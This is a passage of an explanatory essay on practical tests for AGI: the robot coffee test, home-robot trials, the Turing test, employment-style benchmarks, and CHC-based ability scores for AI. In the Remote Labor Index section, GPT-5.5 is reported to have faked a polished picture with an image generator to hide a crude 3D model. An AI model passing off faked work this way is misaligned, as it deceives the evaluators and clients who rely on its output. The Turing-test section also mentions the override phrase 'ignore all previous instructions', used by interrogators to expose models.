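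This argument has weakened because robot developers can now train a robot on a very large number of demonstrations of one kind of task. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains that a person typically guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. A company that wanted publicity could do this in thousands of kitchens, and its robot might then pass the coffee test without being able to learn a new chore in a reasonable time.

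Hall compared the robot with a child, writing that most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience. He guessed that a week of watching and practicing in different homes would prepare a child that age for the vast majority of Wozniak tests. Hall's one week is compatible with Wozniak's 10 or 20 years, because the child has already spent ten years learning about doors, cupboards, hot water and other people, and needs the week only to learn about coffee.

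### Is passing necessary for AGI, or sufficient?

A person doesn't need to pass the coffee test to have general intelligence. Someone paralyzed from the neck down can't carry a kettle, but nobody would say they lack general intelligence. An adult from a place where nobody drinks coffee might also need some instruction. Whether an AI needs to pass depends on the definition of AGI. Google DeepMind's Levels don't require a body, while OpenAI's charter may cover physical work. Hall avoided part of the problem by limiting his claim to *embodied* AGI.

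A person who can't use their hands could still make coffee by directing somebody else, and a system without a body could be tested the same way. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, philh describes trying this in a London flat. He sent photographs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and followed its written instructions.

The attempt went badly. Claude first sent philh to the living room. In the kitchen, it mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, though a jar of real instant coffee stood next to it. It never found the kettle, so he boiled water in a saucepan, which he had to move himself because Claude had mixed up the burners. He ended up with black coffee, which he doesn't like. Claude hadn't had him find milk or sugar, so even with this much help it would have failed Hall's requirement about taste.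 His main impression was that Claude kept trying to make do with things it had already seen instead of asking him to look around.

Readers repeated the experiment with other models. One reported that GPT-5.5 finished in six minutes with one doubtful instruction, though the kitchen was next to the entrance, so the model didn't have to find it. Another reported no real mistakes from Gemini 3 Pro in a smaller, tidier apartment. A third found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 failed badly. One of those two repeatedly directed the user to a button that wasn't the espresso machine's power switch, and so told them the machine was broken. These were single attempts in different kitchens, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They do show that some models can handle much of the recognition and planning when a person does the physical work and interprets vague instructions.

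Passing the coffee test isn't sufficient for AGI either. A robot trained only in kitchens might make coffee in any home and still be unable to check a tax return or learn a card game. Adams and colleagues didn't treat any one scenario as sufficient. They suggested a few dozen related tasks, and thought a team could call its system "almost there" if it did well on tasks covering 90% of their competency areas in several scenarios. They also worried about developers combining separate narrow programs like the kitchen robot's, one for each task.

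A record of where each attempt failed would be more useful than a simple pass or fail, because only some failures involve intelligence. A gripper too weak to open a jar is a hardware problem, while opening the fridge six times to look for a mug is closer to a failure of what people mean by intelligence.

### Moravec's paradox

A system could prove theorems but fail at something a ten-year-old can do. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. He observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He explained that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing and moving feel easy because our brains are so well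 adapted to them, so we underestimate how much work they involve.

Another reason, according to the 2007 post from Charcoal Design, is that people can write down the rules of chess but not how they walk, so programmers had no instructions for walking to give a machine.

Learning from examples avoids that difficulty, but the examples are scarce. Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, a paper from Apple, that text and video accumulate as a by-product of people writing and filming, while records of whole-body movement, matched to what the mover saw and was trying to do, have to be made deliberately. If a person has to act out each example, an hour of data takes at least an hour of work.

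The paradox also applies within robotics. Robots can already do backflips, but DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, ranks folding one towel among their trickiest tasks yet. Hu and colleagues explain that a backflip is choreographed in advance, so the robot can follow a recorded movement without perceiving its surroundings. Sitting down in an unfamiliar living room is harder because the robot has to find the chair and position itself over the seat. Making coffee is harder still because the robot has to handle objects that open, spill, break and get hot.

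Language models have helped mainly with planning, which was already the easier part of the task. The challenge designer interviewed by Scientific American says that these models could work out the steps for making tea two or three years ago, but that picking up the teapot is harder. AI therefore has a jagged profile, meaning that its abilities are superhuman in some areas and below an ordinary person's in others. The coffee test falls in one of the weak areas, so it is a good check on claims that AI can do everything a person can, but a poor measure of how capable a system is at desk work.

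### What robots have done in unfamiliar homes

The trials that come closest differ in what the developers had prepared beforehand and in who was controlling the robot.

Physical Intelligence argued in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics was generalization (doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects) rather than agility or dexterity. The company tested its π0.5 model in the kitchens of homes that weren't in the training data. The model, not a remote human operator, controlled the robot as it followed general instructions to close the cabinets, put items in a drawer, wipe up a spill and put dishes in the sink. Hall's test also takes place in a kitchen, but this robot didn't have to introduce itself or find, brew and serve coffee.

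*The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) describes how the company's next model, π0.6, attempted tasks involving doors, keys and a greasy pan. The designer interviewed by Scientific American had expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence managed both using vision and more demonstrations. Robots are gaining such skills quickly, though learning each one from its own demonstrations is still far from Hall's example of a child.

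**Figure's Helix 2.5.** In September 2026 the robotics company Figure reported the largest of these trials. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work there "without any new training". The robots ran on their own using a model called Helix 2.5. Their three chores were tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed. They completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026).

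Tencent's technology news desk, 腾讯科技, reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that the robot got no credit for partly finishing a chore. It had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, for instance, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 reports in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) that the evaluation was blind.

"Without any new training" means that Figure had not trained the model in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. It had already trained the model on the same three chores in other places, and staff set out the objects before each attempt. The trial therefore tested whether known skills would carry over to a new home, which is part of what Hall wanted. It did not require the robot to get through the front door, deal with the householder, search for supplies, or brew and serve coffee.

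Most of the improvement came from pretraining on Index, Figure's dataset of human behavior. Without it, the same model succeeded only 9% of the time. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it adds a ten-year-old's waking life in about a day. Since no test chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, the improvement seems to come more from broad experience than from practice on the test chores. But a child who had already learned to make beds would succeed in a new house far more than 56% of the time.

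**Apple's HALO.** Hu and colleagues tested a humanoid robot in six real homes that it had never seen and nobody had scanned. It ran on its own, using onboard computers. They trained it entirely in simulation, on 300 hours of movement in 1,000 computer-generated living rooms, offices and bedrooms. In 91% of 360 trials, it completed its task without falling or getting stuck. The six tasks were walking to a named object, sitting on a chair, stepping sideways through a half-open door, crouching under an obstacle, crawling under one and pushing a box. These cover much of the movement that Hall's test requires, but none involved kitchen work or picking anything up.

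HALO did worse when it had to do several tasks in a row. In one real home, it completed 70% of 30 attempts at sequences of two or three tasks, but only half of its attempts at the three-task sequence. In some failures, the robot finished crouching with its head turned away from the box it was supposed to push, and didn't look around for the box. Hu and colleagues recommend adding a basic ability to search, which Hall's robot would need as soon as it entered the house.

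A separate experiment in simulation shows that HALO's ability to cope with new rooms comes from training in many different rooms. Robots trained in a single room sat down successfully in 43% of attempts in new rooms, compared with 81% for those trained in 100 rooms and 84% for those trained in 1,000. A robot trained this way can handle unfamiliar rooms well while knowing only a handful of skills, and a person must still specify each new skill. This is direct evidence against Hall's assumption that success in strange houses would imply general learning.

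The coffee test is hard partly because a robot has to complete a long sequence of steps. If a robot succeeded at each of Hall's seven steps 91% of the time, independently, it would complete all seven in about 52% of homes (0.91⁷). To succeed in 90% of homes, it would need a success rate of about 98.5% on every step. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again can do better, and Helix 2.5 sometimes steps back, repositions itself and retries.

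Some robots already clean homes for paying customers, but this isn't necessarily evidence of what AI can do, because a person may be controlling them. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that a San Francisco woman was satisfied with a $30-an-hour humanoid cleaner from Tau Robotics, which a person operated remotely. A robot controlled this way could pass every step of Hall's protocol, but that would only demonstrate the operator's ability to make coffee. Hall's rules forbid physical help but don't mention remote control, presumably because he thought it was obviously not allowed.

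Several robots have made coffee under easier conditions than the test requires. The most relevant is an arm with seven joints that doctoral student Ruaridh Mon-Williams and colleagues developed at the University of Edinburgh. The university's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes it working in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, it takes spoken instructions, searches for a mug by working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms, and then mixes coffee and water in a set ratio. The search is very close to what Hall wanted, but the arm doesn't enter a house or adjust the recipe to anyone's taste.

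TechSpot reports that Memo, a wheeled robot from the startup Sunday Robotics, filled and tamped the coffee holder of an espresso machine in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid took a cup from a table to a coffee machine and selected a drink on the machine's screen, but it was in a laboratory and had a map. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a coffee task in which the cup and beans are already at the machine, so the robot doesn't have to find them.

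The table lists the nearest result for each of Hall's steps.

| Step | Nearest result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The door | None | Ringing or knocking, and coping with a wrong address |
| The explanation | HALO got through half-open doors in 93% of trials | A householder to persuade |
| The kitchen | HALO walked to named objects in 92% of trials | Searching for a room it couldn't see |
| The supplies | The Edinburgh arm searched unfamiliar drawers for a mug | A whole house to search |
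| The brewing | The Edinburgh arm and Memo made coffee | A stranger's equipment in an unseen home |
| The taste | None | Asking, and changing the recipe |
| The serving | The *Being-0* robot carried a cup to the machine | An unmapped home and somebody to serve |

The conversational steps may be the easiest to add, since language models can already introduce themselves and ask how someone takes their coffee. Getting one robot to complete every step in a single visit is harder.

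### How many homes would a pass take?

A single successful visit would prove little, because the house might have been unusually easy. Hall's comparison with a child who could manage in "the vast majority of homes" suggests that passing requires a high success rate, though he didn't give a number.

If a robot succeeded in 29 out of 29 randomly chosen homes, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 90%. A robot with a rate of 90% or lower would have at most a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of a perfect run. With 28 homes, that chance could be as high as 5.2%, which is just over the 5% limit. If the robot failed once, it would need 45 successes in 46 homes to support the same claim. To show that its rate is above 95%, it would need 59 successes out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%.

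Stricter popular versions of the test still fall well short of this. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) cites one that requires a robot to make coffee without any mistakes in three unfamiliar places, each as complex as an ordinary home. The median expert prediction for passing it was 2034. But three successes out of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds in more than about 37% of homes. A robot that worked in half of all homes would pass one time in eight.

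The homes also have to be a fair sample. Thirty rentals in one part of California won't include many kinds of kitchen found elsewhere. Repeating the task in the same home doesn't solve this, because a drawer that sticks on the first visit will probably stick on the tenth. HALO's 360 trials took place in six homes. A robot that could cope with 90% of homes would have a 53% chance of coping with all six, so even a perfect score there couldn't have established the 90% rate.

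## Which other practical tests were proposed, and what became of them?

Researchers and company leaders have proposed many other tasks as signs of AGI, most of which don't require a body. A language model passed a standard version of Turing's conversation test in 2025. By November 2026, the best model could complete about 41% of a set of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% a year earlier. By then, AI had also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

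### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine. Each witness tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Interrogators can bring up chess, poetry or a toothache, so Turing thought the machine would have to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

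Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The interrogator held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI model, and then judged which was with the person. The median game had only eight messages.

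The machines were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some games used a "persona" prompt, with instructions to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually answers in fewer than five words, leaves out apostrophes and doesn't know much about the world. In the others, the language models got background information and a plain instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The software delayed each message to imitate reading and typing.

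The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

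The study included ELIZA as a control because a machine could score 50% if interrogators were just guessing. They usually recognized ELIZA, so they must have been paying some attention. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person, which is better than the test requires.

This result is weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing hoped. The same GPT-4.5 model won twice as often when prompted to act like a laconic teenager. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Witnesses often seemed more human when they didn't know something, so a machine that knows more than people has to hide that knowledge to pass.

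Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in each game it won. They still conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. The test might be harder to pass with longer games and expert interrogators. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few people tried either.

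### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and that researchers could measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He wanted systems that people could teach to do new jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each one. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

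Nobody has run this test across the whole economy. Two benchmarks from 2025, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, cover some of the work people do on computers.

**GDPval** (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished work.

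Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with the expert's, without being told which is which. They graded a public subset of 220 tasks, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks.

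*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, mostly real jobs that freelancers had already completed. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, video games and data analysis. Three evaluators decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Common failures across the systems included corrupted files and incomplete work, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but agreement was easier to reach because nearly all the work was bad enough to reject.

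*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think AI had almost mastered office work or could hardly do any, depending on the benchmark.

The gap is probably due mainly to the different kinds of work in the two tests. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the result is typically a document or spreadsheet, such as a price quote for medical equipment. The Remote Labor Index favors work that evaluators can look at or listen to, such as a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations. Language models are much better at text than at producing and checking images, sound and video.

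The benchmarks also have different grading standards. A mediocre AI report can win on GDPval if the expert's report is worse, whereas on the Remote Labor Index the work must also be good enough for a client to accept.

Brand and Burnham also point out that the freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with 7 hours for GDPval's tasks. Length now looks like a weaker explanation, because in mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that success on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer. Models finished some long jobs in digital art or coding within minutes but couldn't do some quick ones, such as transcribing music.

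Scores on the index have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the mid-2026 update. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported figures from Anthropic of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the rise between the launch and mid-2026 came from better harnesses. The first systems had an hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026, systems could have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize their work. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first systems and still scored only about 4%, so better models probably account for much of the increase.

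Human graders are still important. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a picture of its 3D model. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good picture. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the fake. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' 6.3%.

A score of 41% doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. Both benchmarks supply the information needed for each task and leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Neither covers physical work, though Nilsson's list includes a cleaner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint about GDPval, arguing that a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where advanced AI will matter most rather than follow shares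 of GDP. That may be sensible for tracking the best models, and it suits the benchmark the paper promotes, but Nilsson wanted to know about jobs in general.

A trial at the research institute Epoch AI comes closer to testing whether a system could be an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the institute's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to find context and use tools, and were graded by the standards Epoch applies to people. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

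*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two in its title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The result is one small employer's judgment of its own kind of work, but it shows why a model that scores well on separate tasks may not be able to do a whole job.

### The robot college student

Ben Goertzel's test requires a robot to enroll at a university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree". The robot would have to follow lectures, finish assignments and learn several subjects over a few years. No robot is known to have done this.

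The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 essay *What is AGI?* called this test probably harder than the coffee test, and the employment test harder still. For work on a computer, that order now looks wrong, since models can complete many freelance projects, while no robot is known to have made coffee in a stranger's house. The full employment test may still be the hardest, because it includes physical jobs.

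Passing the exams alone would be weaker evidence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that tests designed for people rely on every test-taker sharing basic features of human intelligence. We can usually assume that a student who passes a chemistry exam can also follow instructions in a laboratory, but we can't assume this about an AI. A language model may also have been trained on the textbooks, so its degree might show what it already knew rather than what it could learn.

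The robot body seems less important, since a person can earn a degree online and an AI could do the same. A better version of Goertzel's test might use a subject absent from the training data and check what the system has learned by the end of the course.

### The Lovelace test

The Lovelace test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in 2001. A machine passes if it produces something, such as a story, that its designers can't explain from its design and the knowledge they gave it. The machine must be able to repeat the process, which rules out results caused by a one-time hardware fault.

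This test made sense for programs that people wrote by hand. If you wrote all the rules for a story generator and still couldn't explain one of its stories, that would be remarkable. But nobody can trace exactly how a language model produces a particular sentence, so on a strict reading, the model would pass with almost anything it wrote, however bad.

A looser reading has the opposite problem, because a language model could never pass, however original its work, if "it learned from human writing which words tend to follow others" counted as an explanation. The result depends mostly on what we accept as an explanation, so the test measures people's understanding of the machine more than the machine's creativity.

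### Suleyman's million dollars

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would need to find a product, deal with a manufacturer, write the advertising and respond to customers. He wanted to test what a machine could do in the world rather than how well it could talk.

A profit would be hard to fake, but a single success could be luck. If 1,000 systems tried and each had a 1 in 200 chance of finding a product that suddenly became popular, we'd expect about five to pass. A system could also make money by deceiving customers. Repeated attempts in different markets, with an audit of how each system earned its money, would be much better evidence.

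The Remote Labor Index allows a limited comparison with Suleyman's test because it records what clients paid for each project. When the index launched, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper work. Manus also didn't have to find clients, set prices or risk any money, which are the hardest parts of Suleyman's test.

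### Hassabis and relativity

To test whether a system can make discoveries, Demis Hassabis proposes training it only on knowledge from before a certain date and seeing whether it arrives at Einstein's theory of relativity. A cutoff in 1911, for example, would leave out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system couldn't recall the theory, so it would have to work out that physics needed a new account of gravity.

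The test would be hard to run fairly. Later knowledge could get into the training data through a modern introduction to an old book or a scan with the wrong date. Much less text survives from before 1911 than from today, so a model trained on it might fail because it had too little to learn from. The question could also give away part of the answer, because asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time already includes some of Einstein's work.

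Unsolved problems avoid the first difficulty because they have no known answer to leak. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models solved two open problems in black hole physics. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized it (rewrote it in a language that a computer can check step by step) and verified it.

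These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know. They still differ from what Hassabis wants, because people had already stated the problems, whereas Einstein also had to decide which question to ask.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet in December 2024. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and they agree that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

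Marcus and Brundage will agree on a panel of judges. They left out physical tasks. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with a modest amount of money and labor, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. No panel has ruled yet, so the last column is my reading of the evidence as of late 2026.

| | Task | Where it stands |
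|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Open |
| 2 | Do much the same for a new novel | Probably within reach |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without invented facts | Possible, but reliability is unproven |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve its puzzles | Partly shown |
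| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Possible, but reliability is unproven |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partly shown |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not shown |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Disputable |
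| 10 | Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Nearly met |

The case is strongest for task 10. Anthropic says its new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and Astra did the same for the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet's suggested test requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Two proofs don't quite show that a model could pass, but they make it look achievable.

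The same mathematical work is also relevant to task 9. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem would be a major achievement, but the judges might not call it a scientific discovery or think it changed how people understand a field. The black-hole results are more clearly science, and the judges would have to decide how important they are.

For task 4, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models now win over 90% of runs of the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its base difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to beat it. This isn't yet the fast learning that the task requires, because the result covers one well-known game and the improvement came from newer models rather than a few hours of play.

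Models also seem to invent facts less often, which matters for tasks 3 and 5. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations (made-up statements). But a single invented case can ruin a legal brief, so a general impression isn't enough to show that a model can do these tasks. On task 6, Anthropic says its models helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but this doesn't show that a non-expert could ask for a large program and get one without bugs.

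The threshold of eight out of ten is high because tasks 7, 8 and 9 all require prize-winning work, and a system that failed all three could score at most seven. To pass, a system must do at least one thing that almost no human can. An intelligent adult might manage only the first four tasks. Passing would be good evidence of general ability, but a system could have general ability and still fail.

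Around January 2025, well before the mathematical results of 2026, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

### What people conclude when a machine passes

People have often thought that a task required general intelligence, then changed their minds when a machine did it, with chess the usual example. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) noticed something similar in arguments about Turing's test. Critics said the test had misdirected AI by focusing too much on behavior and language, yet they asked for tests that were even more demanding.

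This can seem unfair, because no computer can ever succeed if people stop counting each ability as intelligence once a computer has it. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment may have done something similar, since few of them asked the chess and arithmetic questions that Turing had imagined, and answering such questions correctly no longer helps a witness seem human.

*Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, offers a more charitable reading. As AI improves, we are "learning as much about the question as we are about the answer". A test task is only a guess about what requires general ability, and a machine can prove the guess wrong by doing the task without that ability. Deep Blue could play chess but do nothing else, so people were right to decide that chess didn't require general ability.

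The same reply is less convincing for GPT-4.5, which could also write code and translate. Its Turing test result may be poor evidence of general intelligence, but that doesn't make it a narrow system like Deep Blue. When a system passes a test, it is fairer to check what else it can do, especially on tasks its developers didn't prepare it for.

Am I Stronger Yet? suggests that the important question now is whether an AI can "hold down a job". Nilsson proposed this test in 2005, before machines learned to talk.

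## Can an AI system be scored on human cognitive abilities?

Psychologists measure people's mental abilities with standard tests, and researchers can adapt these tests for AI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues did this for ten abilities and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% means AGI. A stricter way of combining almost the same results gives GPT-4 about 7% and GPT-5 about 24%. Google DeepMind published a rival scheme in March 2026, but without scores for any real model.

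### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and how good it is at each. "Well-educated" here describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the tests cover, which corresponds to a score of 100%. Many graduates would presumably score lower. But the standard is still one person's abilities, not the combined expertise of every profession.

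They chose the abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on history tests, both tests may depend on a shared ability.

CHC theory has three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who are strong in one broad ability to be strong in others. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model, at least implicitly. *M3GIA* (2024), an earlier benchmark based on CHC, lists 16 broad abilities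 but finds substantial consensus on only nine.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the CHC list of human cognitive abilities with the list used to score AI. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and built their ten domains from the rest. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

### Turning human tests into tests for AI

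Each domain consists of narrower abilities that are scored separately. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. In one theory of mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are moldy, and the model has to say whether Mary is likely to know.

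The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have long used with people. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to infer it from feedback on whether each choice was right. One question used to test for hallucinations is how Napoleon won his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, so a good answer has to correct the premise.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of setting fixed questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed test makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, and the researchers recommend rephrasing questions as a further check. Two graders could reach different scores, but the researchers accept this and leave readers to judge whether a particular grader was reasonable.

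### The scores behind 27% and 57%

Each domain is out of 10, so the totals are percentages.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognizing letters, understanding documents, writing and proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
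| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech and music, and speaking naturally | 0 | 6 |
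| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't handle at all in this assessment. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Three domains didn't improve, including memory retrieval, where both models got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations.

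Both models scored low on speed because they got full marks for reading, writing and doing arithmetic quickly but nothing on the other seven speed tests, which include reacting to an image and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 could handle images and sound, but slowly.

These scores are now more than a year old. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November 2026. A new score would not capture some of the most impressive recent progress. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem couldn't score any higher in that domain.

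### Why long-term memory storage scored zero

The storage tests check whether a system can learn something and retain it. For example, a user might ask for an address mentioned earlier that day, the ending of the previous day's novel draft, or a balance sheet in the format discussed that week. GPT-5 scored zero out of ten points.

An LLM acquires most of its knowledge in training, and ordinary use doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training sets. The model can use anything in its current context, but it keeps no record of its own once that text is gone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the background in every new interaction. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

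Storing new information is a separate ability from retrieving what the model already knows. A model can give the date of the Congress of Vienna, which it learned in training, yet be unable to say what its user asked for yesterday.

### What an average can hide

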